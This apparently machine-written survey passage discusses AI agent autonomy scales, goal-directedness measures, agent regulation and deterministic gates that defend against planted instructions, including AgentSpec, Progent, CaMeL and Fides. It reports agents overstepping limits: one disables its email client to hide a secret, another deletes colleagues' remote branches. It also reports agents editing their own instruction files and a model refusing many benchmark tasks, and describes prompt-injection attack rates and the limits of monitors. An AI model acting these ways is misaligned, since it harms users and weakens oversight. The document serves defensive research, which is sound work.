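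The *Scientist AI* proposal gives up less of the market for agents than Karnofsky's did, because the system could be used to supervise them. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability of various harms, and the action would go ahead only if the risk was acceptable. Gwern's economic argument is weaker here because no person has to approve each action. But the *Scientist AI* paper is a research plan, and it devotes a section to ways that agency might emerge in the system by accident.

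### Measuring goal-directedness

It is hard to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal because failure can have two causes. A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be bad at the task, or it may be capable of a better tower and not use its abilities. Everitt and colleagues separate these with a score:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, careful measurement would let the model reach 17 cm, and it reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. To estimate R*, the researchers tested each skill separately, for instance by asking the model only to measure a block, and then simulated the tower it could have built.

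None of the eight models tested in spring 2025 was fully goal-directed across the tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it took only one of each block before moving on. These models are old, and newer ones may well be more persistent.

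*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in more detail. The model saw a whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The mazes ranged from 7 to 15 squares a side, with six wall densities. The researchers made ten mazes of each kind and ran the model ten times in each, for 3,000 runs in all. They then compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model did worse in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

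They then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the useless key, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but still picked up the key in 17%. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would have picked it up in about half of runs.

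Removing the door resembles the third step of the mouse test, because it makes the key irrelevant to the goal. The model mostly passes, since it picked up the key far less often once it had no use. But the model still had some tendency to pick up keys, perhaps because they usually matter in the games and stories it learned from. Some of the pickups may also have been accidental, since the model collects a key just by stepping on its square.

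Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs called probes to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look aimless from outside may be sensible given the map's errors.

Mazes have the advantage of a precise goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures based on behaviour have problems when the goal is vague or coarse, or when several agents are involved. Many real requests are vague, such as "clean up old branches", and nobody can calculate the best possible move for them.

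### A goal, or a character that has one

In these experiments, the researchers gave the model its goal. It is much less clear whether a language model has goals of its own. It first learns to predict text that people wrote, and a lot of that text describes people who want things. On one view, the model itself wants nothing but produces the words and actions of a character who does, and a different prompt would produce a different character. Everitt and colleagues raise the related possibility that language models aren't best understood as agents at all. But Gwern, after seeing how well GPT-3, an early language model, could play the part of an agent, concluded that a system that only predicts text can start to plan without anyone having designed it to.

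The evidence so far fits more than one view. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, just as an actor would respond to direction. But the ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that goal-directedness belongs to the model. Defenders of the character view could answer that training gives each model a default character, which it plays unless a prompt changes it.

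*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose their own goals in a task from cognitive science. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. If the models were playing human characters, they did it poorly here. The similarity between copies suggests that training has left each model with stable habits, though a habit of choosing certain goals falls short of a goal that the model would protect.

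Bengio and colleagues argue that a highly capable system could be dangerous even if it only imitated human goals, because ordinary human goals include staying alive. Whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character it plays matters more to someone who wants to change the goal. A new prompt, or a sentence an attacker has hidden in a web page, may be enough to replace a character's goal. If training has built the goal into the model, the developer will probably have to retrain the model.

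## Autonomy as a matter of degree, and what depends on the definition

Both kinds of definition classify a system as either an agent or not, but the properties they rely on come in degrees. A company can let a model handle one step of a process or nearly all of them. Everitt and colleagues scored goal-directedness as a fraction. Several researchers therefore want to ask how much of an agent a system is, and in which respects, instead of whether it is one.

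In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat autonomy as a matter of degree mainly for a practical reason. They argue that applying one standard to everything called an agent will burden harmless systems or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight. Engineers already grade self-driving cars on a scale from no automation to full automation, and two of the scales below copy it.

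### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper's five levels therefore describe what the user does. The paper illustrates every level with the same agent and the same request. The agent is a capable model that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer, and the user asks it how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

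1. The user is an operator, who decides what to look for and where. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code.
2. The user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. When the agent meets a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for advice, for instance on which areas of research to explore further. The user can comment on its work or pause it, but can't edit the work directly.
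4. The user is an approver. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It ignores articles it can't open, picks the datasets itself, and stops only when it needs something like a password or a final decision on the report's format.
5. The user is an observer, who can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch.

Since the model and tools stay the same, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Reid and colleagues similarly write that approval checkpoints in the harness control an agent's autonomy. OpenAI's Operator is only at level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, although OpenAI launched it with a definition that stressed independence.

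Developers can make a strong model ask before every step, but autonomy is harder to separate from capability when measuring it. For example, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user gives more help in each round, from simple approvals to advice, until the agent reaches the target. Its level depends on how much help it needed.

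The test measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the five levels describe how much involvement its design calls for. A weak agent that never asks for help would therefore fail the first round and receive a low level, even though in real use it would delete branches without consulting anyone. Agents like this, which need much more help than they ask for, are the most dangerous.

### Knowing when to hand over

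In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) makes this ability to ask for help part of the autonomy scale, from 0 to 5. At level 0, a factory arm repeats its movements even if the part is missing. At level 1, a grammar checker suggests corrections. At level 2, a robot vacuum works alone until it meets a new obstacle. At level 3, a surgical robot closes a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At level 4, a warehouse robot runs continuously inside a fenced area, under supervisors who can override it. At level 5, a system needs no human oversight.

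The important step is from level 2 to level 3, where the machine begins to decide when to return control to a person. A vacuum cleaner stops because it is stuck, but a coding agent with a shell seldom gets stuck because it can nearly always try another command. Nothing blocked the agent that deleted the remote branches, so to hand over at the right moment it would have had to recognise that "clean up old branches" was ambiguous.

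*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) applied Mirsky's scale to OpenClaw agents after twenty researchers had spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents had email accounts, unrestricted shell access and permission to rewrite their own instructions. The paper still placed them at level 2, because they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. One agent was under pressure to keep something confidential and had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client. It did not properly check whether the secret was gone.

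Li and colleagues rate OpenClaw at up to level 4 on a different five-level scale, because it can break down a complex goal and complete it from start to finish. The two ratings can both be right, since Li's scale describes what the software allows and Mirsky's describes how well the agent judges its own limits. On Mirsky's scale, moving from level 2 to level 3 should make an agent safer, so someone who saw only the numbers might mistake "level 2" for a low-risk system.

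Agents also sometimes do less on their own than they are allowed to. OpenClaw can prompt an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but the agents Shapira and colleagues studied usually waited for detailed instructions, and one did so even after being told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling may explain some of this, although the researchers saw no change after fixing it.

Mirsky's larger aim is to let machines disobey when obedience would do harm, as a guide dog does when it refuses to lead its owner into traffic. At level 4, a warehouse robot could break through its fence to move explosives away from a fire. The case for refusal is strong when the machine can detect a danger that the person can't, and refusing usually leaves things as they were. Breaking a limit is much harder to defend, because an agent that misjudges the situation can do what the limit was meant to prevent.

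### Several dimensions instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy is how much the system can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter. They give both Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, a 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo scores only 1 for efficacy, because it can only affect a game, while Claude scores 3. Waymo's self-driving car scores 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, but its generality is 2, below Claude's 3, because it only drives.

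The efficacy score combines two judgements. One is whether the system's impact is minor, intermediate or comprehensive. The other is whether it acts in a simulation, through people ("mediated") or directly on the physical world. If each of these is numbered from 1 to 3, the score works out as:

efficacy = impact + environment − 1

A system that can only observe scores 0. A robot with a minor impact on the physical world scores 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, and so does a program with complete control of a simulation. The score therefore omits an important difference, which is that only the robot can hurt someone.

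Coding agents don't fit these environments well. In a mediated environment, a person has to turn the system's output into an effect, and in a physical one, the system handles tangible objects. A command that deletes a shared branch takes effect without a person carrying it out or any tangible object being handled. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel noticed this problem with Claude, which they describe as acting mostly through people but sometimes directly through other software. An unattended coding agent in 2026 acts mostly through software.

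Lassiter and Bent collect ways to measure each of their five dimensions, but don't combine the dimensions into a score. One measure of autonomy is the human intervention rate, which can be a share of tasks or of steps. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 20 steps each, and a supervisor intervenes once in each of 30 tasks. The rate is 30% by task but 1.5% by step (30 out of 2,000), and a company could honestly advertise either figure. A low rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may have done well or nobody may have been watching.

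### One coding agent on every scale

The table places one coding agent on each scale under two settings. It also includes a scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, that Lassiter and Bent reproduce. On the OECD scale, a system with low autonomy acts only if a person approves, one with medium autonomy acts unless a person stops it, and one with high autonomy acts with no human involvement.

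| Scale | Asks before every command | Runs unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | 1 or 4, depending on what counts | 4, or 5 if the user can only switch it off |
| Mirsky, 0 to 5 | 1 or 2 | 2, or 3 if it hands back tasks that are beyond it |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only, 0 to 5 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| OECD, four grades | Low | High, or medium if someone is ready to stop it |
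| Lassiter and Bent, five dimensions | Lower on autonomy | Higher on autonomy, the same on the rest |

Feng and colleagues' scale combines permission with planning, so a coding agent on the cautious setting, where it asks before every command, could be placed at either of two levels. It resembles level 1 in doing nothing that the user hasn't approved. But at level 1 the user also makes the plan, whereas this agent makes its own, which resembles level 4. Its user may approve forty commands in a row without ever having agreed to their combined result.

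Mirsky's scale is the least sensitive to the approval setting. If the harness stops the agent before every command, the agent hasn't decided to hand over control, so the approval prompts don't show that it recognises its limits. But the setting may change Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score, because a person must now approve each command before it takes effect. Their dimensions are therefore not fully independent.

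The best scale depends on the decision it is used for. Someone designing an approval screen needs to know the user's role, but for someone leaving an agent to work overnight, it matters more whether the agent will stop when it should and how much damage it could do if it doesn't.

### Bounded autonomy

Most of these scales measure how independently of people an agent acts, which reveals little about what it can access. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to act. A program that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for advice has low autonomy and high agency.

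Bounded autonomy combines freedom from people with limits on what the agent can do. The agent must be unable to change these limits, which can apply to:

- tools, meaning the functions the agent can call;
- scope, meaning the files, accounts and people that those tools can affect;
- time, including the number of turns before the agent must stop;
- spending, both on purchases and on the computing the agent uses;
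- reversibility, meaning which actions it may take if nobody could undo them.

A team could let an agent clean up branches in one developer's local copy, using only Git commands, running for at most 20 minutes and spending at most two dollars. The team could also forbid it to delete any branch that exists nowhere else. Within those limits, the agent could choose which branches to delete and in what order without asking anyone. Restricting the agent to the local copy would have prevented the deletion of the remote branches, but the limits on time and spending would not have.

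Limiting an agent's tools can backfire if it still has shell access. The OpenClaw agent that couldn't delete one email used its wider access to disable the whole email client. Limits also make tasks harder. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count "achieve X without letting Y happen" as a more complex goal than X alone. A model may therefore fail more often within tight limits, though its failures should do less damage.

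The requirement that the agent can't change its limits excludes much current practice. Shapira and colleagues let their agents edit the files containing their operating instructions, so an agent could have deleted any limit that existed only there. By contrast, an agent can have complete freedom from its user and still be tightly bounded. Feng and colleagues think level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

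### What studies count

The choice of definition affects what data researchers collect. Anthropic's broad 2026 definition, for example, suited its study of individual tool calls. Rare events look rarer in such data than in data on whole sessions. Suppose one call in 1,000 does something irreversible and a typical session contains 100 calls. If these events occur at random, the chance that a session contains at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Researchers counting calls would report a rate of 0.1% for the same behaviour.

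Someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone for an hour needs the per-session figure. Sessions also show the user's request and the order of events, both of which are needed to tell whether a deletion was overreach. But counting sessions gives a two-minute task the same weight as one that runs all night.

Studies can also differ in which products they include. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed 102 products whose sellers call them agents, whether or not they work like agents. They sorted the advertised uses into operating other software, creating things such as slides, and providing research or recommendations. This is sensible for studying marketing, but it includes products that mainly recommend things. An incident rate calculated over all 102 would make agents look safer than a rate for products that can send emails or run commands.

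Lassiter and Bent see the same problem in performance research, where people compare results for "agents" even though one may call a single tool and another may pursue a long task.

### What users expect

Shome and colleagues also watched 31 people who had never used an agent try two products that do take actions, Operator and Manus. In an hour-long session, each person attempted two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, or deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

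Many participants didn't know how much the agent would do with a request. Some typed only the first step, expecting to continue from there, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote very long prompts because they thought they had one chance to get it right. The researchers call this hesitation "prompt gambling".

People were also unsure about their own part in the work. When Operator asked participants to take over so that they could sign in to Google Slides, some thought they had to make the slides themselves. One complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent, and many didn't realise that Operator had stopped working. Participants still liked the products, with average usability scores between about 70 and 91 out of 100 across tasks. However, the tasks were deliberately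 easy, and the products' novelty may have raised the scores.

Lassiter and Bent use this study to argue that loose definitions shape what users expect. The study supports that only indirectly, because no participants tried the products with a clearer explanation. It shows more directly that the products didn't make clear who was supposed to do what. A description of the user's role, like those in Feng and colleagues' levels, might have helped the people who misunderstood the request to sign in, but a better definition of "agent" probably would not have.

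### What rules apply

The European Union's AI Act regulates agents without defining them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the Act defines an "AI system" by what it does so that the law wouldn't have to be updated whenever the technology changed. The law firm Linklaters lists seven elements of that definition, one of which is that the system operates with "varying levels of autonomy". A system can therefore qualify as an AI system whether or not it asks for approval.

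In November 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi (2025) reported the exchange in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that "AI agent" has no legal definition, but holds that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover agents. The Commission calls its position preliminary.

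Most of the obligations that apply to an agent depend on how it is used. Transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people, and the European Commission (2026) mentions these agents alongside chatbots. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, will bring stricter duties from December 2027 or August 2028, including human oversight. Draft guidelines would treat several linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A company then couldn't avoid the rules by giving each agent a harmless-looking part of the job. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk rules, even if it ran unattended.

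The degree of autonomy matters more for the underlying model. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as a systemic risk, which brings further duties for its provider.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It describes features that agents usually share, such as planning and acting over several steps towards a user's goal, without strictly defining the term. Its first recommendation is to assess and bound the risks in advance, partly by limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. This is close to bounded autonomy as defined above.

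The United States has an official but non-binding description of agents. In a request for information in January, the standards agency NIST (2026) described agent systems as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". Like Willison's definition, this mostly defines agents by their structure. The next month NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which uses the looser phrase "agents capable of autonomous actions".

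In October, NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, repeated much of the January wording in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), but replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The definition doesn't require superhuman ability, and Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reported the document as guidance on AI agents. In November, NIST (2026) used the new term again in a draft on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems". The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

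The October guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine the operator's limits on the task or human oversight. Whether the branch deletion would count depends on whether "clean up old branches" was an instruction to delete shared ones. The same deletion would not count if an attacker had caused it with a sentence hidden in a file, because the definition excludes actions that an attacker directed.

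## The case for fixed rules enforced outside the model

A deterministic gate can block a command to delete a shared branch, whatever led the agent to issue it. Because the gate contains no model, nothing written in a prompt, a web page or the agent's own reasoning can change how it applies its rules. A developer can also run last month's tool calls through a new rule and see exactly which ones it would have blocked. Running them through a reviewing model gives only an estimate, because the model may respond differently to a small change in wording. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 that got past a dozen defences of this less certain kind, and concludes that such defences are not enough by themselves where security is critical.

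### The reference monitor

The theory behind these gates is much older than language models. In 1972, James Anderson wrote a study of computer security for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The study described a reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to use a file or another resource. A reference monitor must meet three requirements:

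- It checks every attempt, with no way around it.
- The programs it controls cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to agents in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their system, FORGE, treats the model as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and makes no assumptions about how the model reasons. They guarantee that FORGE enforces its rules if it intercepts every consequential action before the action takes effect and no rule lets the agent modify FORGE's monitor. They also assume that the rules match what the user intends and that the monitor receives accurate facts.

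Many agents in use don't meet all of Anderson's requirements. For example, searches that run on a model company's servers bypass the developer's gate, and a coding agent may be able to edit the file where its harness stores its permissions. The third requirement is the best argument for leaving models out of the gate. An engineer can read a few dozen rules and the code that applies them in an afternoon, but nobody can work out what a reviewing model will allow by reading its billions of numbers.

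### What a monitor can guarantee

In "Enforceable Security Policies" (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program one step at a time and halts it if the next step would break the policy. Schneider proved that this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, so it can't enforce liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

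The proof relies on the fact that the monitor has access only to the steps so far, so it can't allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will correct it. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. The monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are policies where each violation becomes final at an identifiable step.

A monitor that works by halting the agent can enforce a rule only if there is a moment when halting prevents a violation. For "the agent never deletes a shared branch", that moment is just before the delete command runs. "The agent eventually deletes every old branch" has no such moment, because an agent that has done nothing for an hour could still start. Adding a deadline would set a time when the rule is broken, but halting the agent then wouldn't delete any branches. Some safety properties, which are rules that something must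 never happen, can't be enforced this way either, because the monitor may be unable to observe the harmful step or stop it.

A gate can thus guarantee that an agent does no harm of a specified kind, but it can't make the agent useful. A gate that blocks every action would satisfy the rule about branches. A fair test of a gate must therefore count both the harm and the harmless tasks it prevents.

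Schneider also showed that this kind of monitor can't enforce limits on the flow of information exactly. An email reveals a secret if a different secret would have led to a different email, but a monitor observes only what happened. Systems that track data therefore enforce a stricter rule that treats anything computed from a secret as secret, so they block some emails that would have revealed nothing.

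### Deny, allow, then ask

The simplest gates are lists of permissions. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common arrangement in which the harness first applies rules that deny actions, then rules that allow them, and finally asks a person about anything left over. A short list for the branch example might be:

```
deny    git push with --delete
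allow   any other use of git
ask     everything else
```

The order matters when rules overlap. Suppose a colleague later shortens the second line to "any use of git". The delete command then matches the first two lines, but the harness still blocks it because it applies the denial first. If the harness applied permissions first, the colleague would have removed the protection without noticing. Because the harness checks denials first, nobody can weaken a prohibition by adding a permission, which is useful when a company, a team and a user all contribute rules. The drawback is that any exception has to go into the prohibition itself, so a team that wants agents to delete their own temporary branches must rewrite the first line.

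FORGE also gives prohibitions priority, but when no rule applies it follows a default the developer chose. Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. They warn that broad categories block safe actions, while narrow ones take a lot of work to maintain.

Rules like these are already common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 14 let users write policies and 16 let them set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may use. The count of 14 overstates the use of deterministic gates because it includes rules files, which nothing enforces.

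### One rule in full

More elaborate gates have their own languages. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present one in which each rule consists of an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they all hold. A rule for the branch example would look like this:

```
rule @keep_shared_branches
trigger
    Shell
check
    deletes_remote_branch
enforce
    stop
end
```

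The condition is a short function that the author of the rule supplies. In simplified Python, it could be:

```
def deletes_remote_branch(command):
    words = command.split()
    is_push = words[:2] == ["git", "push"]
    deletes = any(w in ("--delete", "-d") or w.startswith(":")
                  for w in words)
    return is_push and deletes
```

The agent first requests `git branch --remotes`. This is a shell command, so it triggers the rule, but its second word isn't `push`. The function returns false and the command runs. The agent then requests `git push origin --delete`, followed by the names of the branches. This time the function returns true, and AgentSpec ends the task before the command can delete the colleagues' branches.

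The last part of the function covers another way to write the same request in Git, which puts a colon before the branch name. The rule's author had to know about this form to include it.

The author could also replace `stop` with `user_inspection`, so that the user must approve the action before it runs. Other options are to run an action the developer chose in advance, or to tell the model which rule it broke and have it plan a different step. With the last option, a model chooses what to do next, but ordinary code still blocks the original command.

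Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested their rules on 750 requests for risky code, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent refused or failed to act on many of them and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. Most of the programs the rules missed were in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91%, which matches the paper's headline figure of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

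In a second test, on an agent that controls a household robot, the rules stopped every dangerous task in ten categories. Without them, the robot completed as many as 79% of the dangerous tasks in one category, which involved dropping and breaking things. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%. Checking the rules took less than three milliseconds, while an average run took 9.8 seconds for the robot and 25.4 seconds for the code agent.

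These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. The results show that a short list of rules can cover many variations of a known danger, though they are much weaker evidence of how well rules handle dangers that nobody has described.

### Rules that change with the task

A ban on deleting shared branches suits almost any task, but many permissions depend on what the user asked for. For example, an agent should be able to send an email if the user requested one, but probably not if the user only wanted a summary of their inbox. Writing separate rules for every possible request would be impractical.

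In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules and ordinary code enforces them. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has opened anything untrusted. It then writes rules about tools and their arguments, such as one that allows Slack messages only to Alice. The code checks each tool call against the rules that forbid calls, then against the rules that allow them, and blocks the call if no rule applies.

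The agent may learn something during the task that justifies different rules, so the model can propose changes. A proposal could also result from an instruction planted in a document. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that can work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, then a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

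A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals the agent's permissions can stay the same or shrink, but they can't grow. The solver establishes this for every possible call, whereas ordinary testing covers only the calls that someone thought to try.

Progent might still have let the agent delete the shared branches. The model that writes the rules would have read the same request, "clean up old branches", and could also have taken it to include shared ones. The code would then have enforced a rule that was too broad. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests can lead to such rules. A team can guard against this with a fixed policy that applies to every task and overrides the rules written for a particular one.

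AgentDojo is a benchmark of tasks involving email, banking, Slack and travel in which some of the data contains planted instructions. An agent using GPT-4o carried out the planted instruction in 39.9% of cases with no defence and in 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every proposed change to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed a decision. Handwritten rules also reduced the rate on ASB to zero. The remaining failures therefore came from overly permissive rules, which the code enforced correctly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models benefit less from Progent. Claude Sonnet 4 followed planted instructions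 in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it.

### Planning before reading

Progent checks what a call contains but not where its contents came from. An email to a supplier may be fine if its text comes from a public brochure, and a serious leak if it comes from the payroll. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced a design called CaMeL in 2025 that tracks this. It also prevents untrusted text from adding steps to the agent's plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

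1. A planning model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that sets out all the tool calls in advance.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the results in variables, which the planning model never reads.
3. If the program needs to understand some text, such as to find a date in an email, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of the sources of every value. Before each tool call, it checks them against the security policies, for instance to stop private data going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

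For the branch example, the program might list the branches, have the second model pick out the ones that look abandoned, and delete those. If a file in the repository contained instructions for AI agents to delete something else, the planning model would never read them. But CaMeL treats the user's request and the planner's reading of it as trusted. In Anthropic's case nobody had planted any instructions, and a planner that misread the request would have written a program that deleted shared branches. Only a policy like the rule above would have stopped it. Kolluri and colleagues, who work on similar defences, accept that these defences can replace human approval as protection against attacks but not against a model's mistakes.

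Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many fewer tasks agents complete when they run CaMeL. They tested it without security policies, so the losses come from fixing the plan in advance, and adding policies could increase them. They used AssetOpsBench, which contains industrial maintenance tasks, and MultiAgentDojo, their own version of AgentDojo. In both, one agent assigns work to several others, and each agent ran CaMeL separately. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed, with margins of error of roughly 6 to 11 points.

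| Model | AssetOpsBench, without and with CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4%, 67.0% | 91.1%, 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5%, 82.1% | 86.6%, 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2%, 64.3% | 78.4%, 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9%, 55.4% | 76.3%, 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3%, 20.5% | 27.8%, 13.4% |

Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it recognised them as a security test. Its MultiAgentDojo figures therefore cover only the 45 tasks it accepted.

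Most of the losses occurred because an agent discovered partway through a task that it needed another step. An ordinary agent would have taken it, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that stronger models cope better because they foresee more of the paths they might need. That pattern is fairly clear on MultiAgentDojo, but on AssetOpsBench Claude Fable 5 lost 21 points, more than the much older GPT-4.1.

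CaMeL reduced the average success rate of planted instructions across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successes occurred when one agent passed text it had read to another, which treated the text as a request from its user. The researchers removed this weakness with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No planted instruction succeeded against multi-CaMeL in 949 cases for each model, but the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 percentage points.

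GPT-5.5 resisted every planted instruction without any defence, so on this benchmark it completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and gained no measurable benefit. Defenders of CaMeL can reply that a fixed set of attacks shows little about what a determined attacker could do. In a large public competition that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite, people found attacks that worked on every frontier model tested. If they are right, CaMeL's value lies in its guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and whether that justifies a drop of 5 or 20 points in task completion depends on what the agent could damage.

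### Labels, and fewer questions for people

Other designs relax CaMeL's fixed plan by putting labels on data. Fides, from Microsoft, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. The planner can read an untrusted document, but the planner's whole context then becomes untrusted. From that point, the gate blocks consequential actions or sends them to a person.

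Labels can also record who may read something. In an example from *Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to a command shell for agents, users A, B and C may read one document and users B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read anything derived from both.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests made such designs look worse than they are. Completion rates on AgentDojo fell by up to 30%, but the tests compared a protected agent that couldn't ask anyone for help with an unprotected agent that could do anything. Many real products ask a person before each consequential action. Unlike those products, an agent with labels has to ask only about the actions its rules don't clear.

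With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the agent that asked about everything needed 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. Basic labels reduced this to 32.4 and Fides to 18.8, with about the same number of tasks completed. The researchers then built Prudentia, which gives the planner the rules so it can avoid breaking them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once, so an email with ten things to do needs one question instead of ten. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks with no human help, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 24.3% for the agent that asked about everything.

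Fixed rules handle the calls that are clearly safe and leave people fewer decisions. This is probably the best practical argument for them, because it applies even to people who want a human in charge. However, the experiment only counted the approval questions, and it assumed that people would approve the calls in any task the agent completed successfully.

As labeled data moves through a system, restrictions accumulate and the agent can do less and less. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this label creep. Its simulations show that the number of agents and the way tools are divided among them strongly affect how labels spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. It suggests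 that a person, or a digital signature from a known maintainer, could justify relaxing some of them. Wang, Li and Tian found no labels of this kind in any of the 21 products, so the evidence for them still comes from benchmarks.

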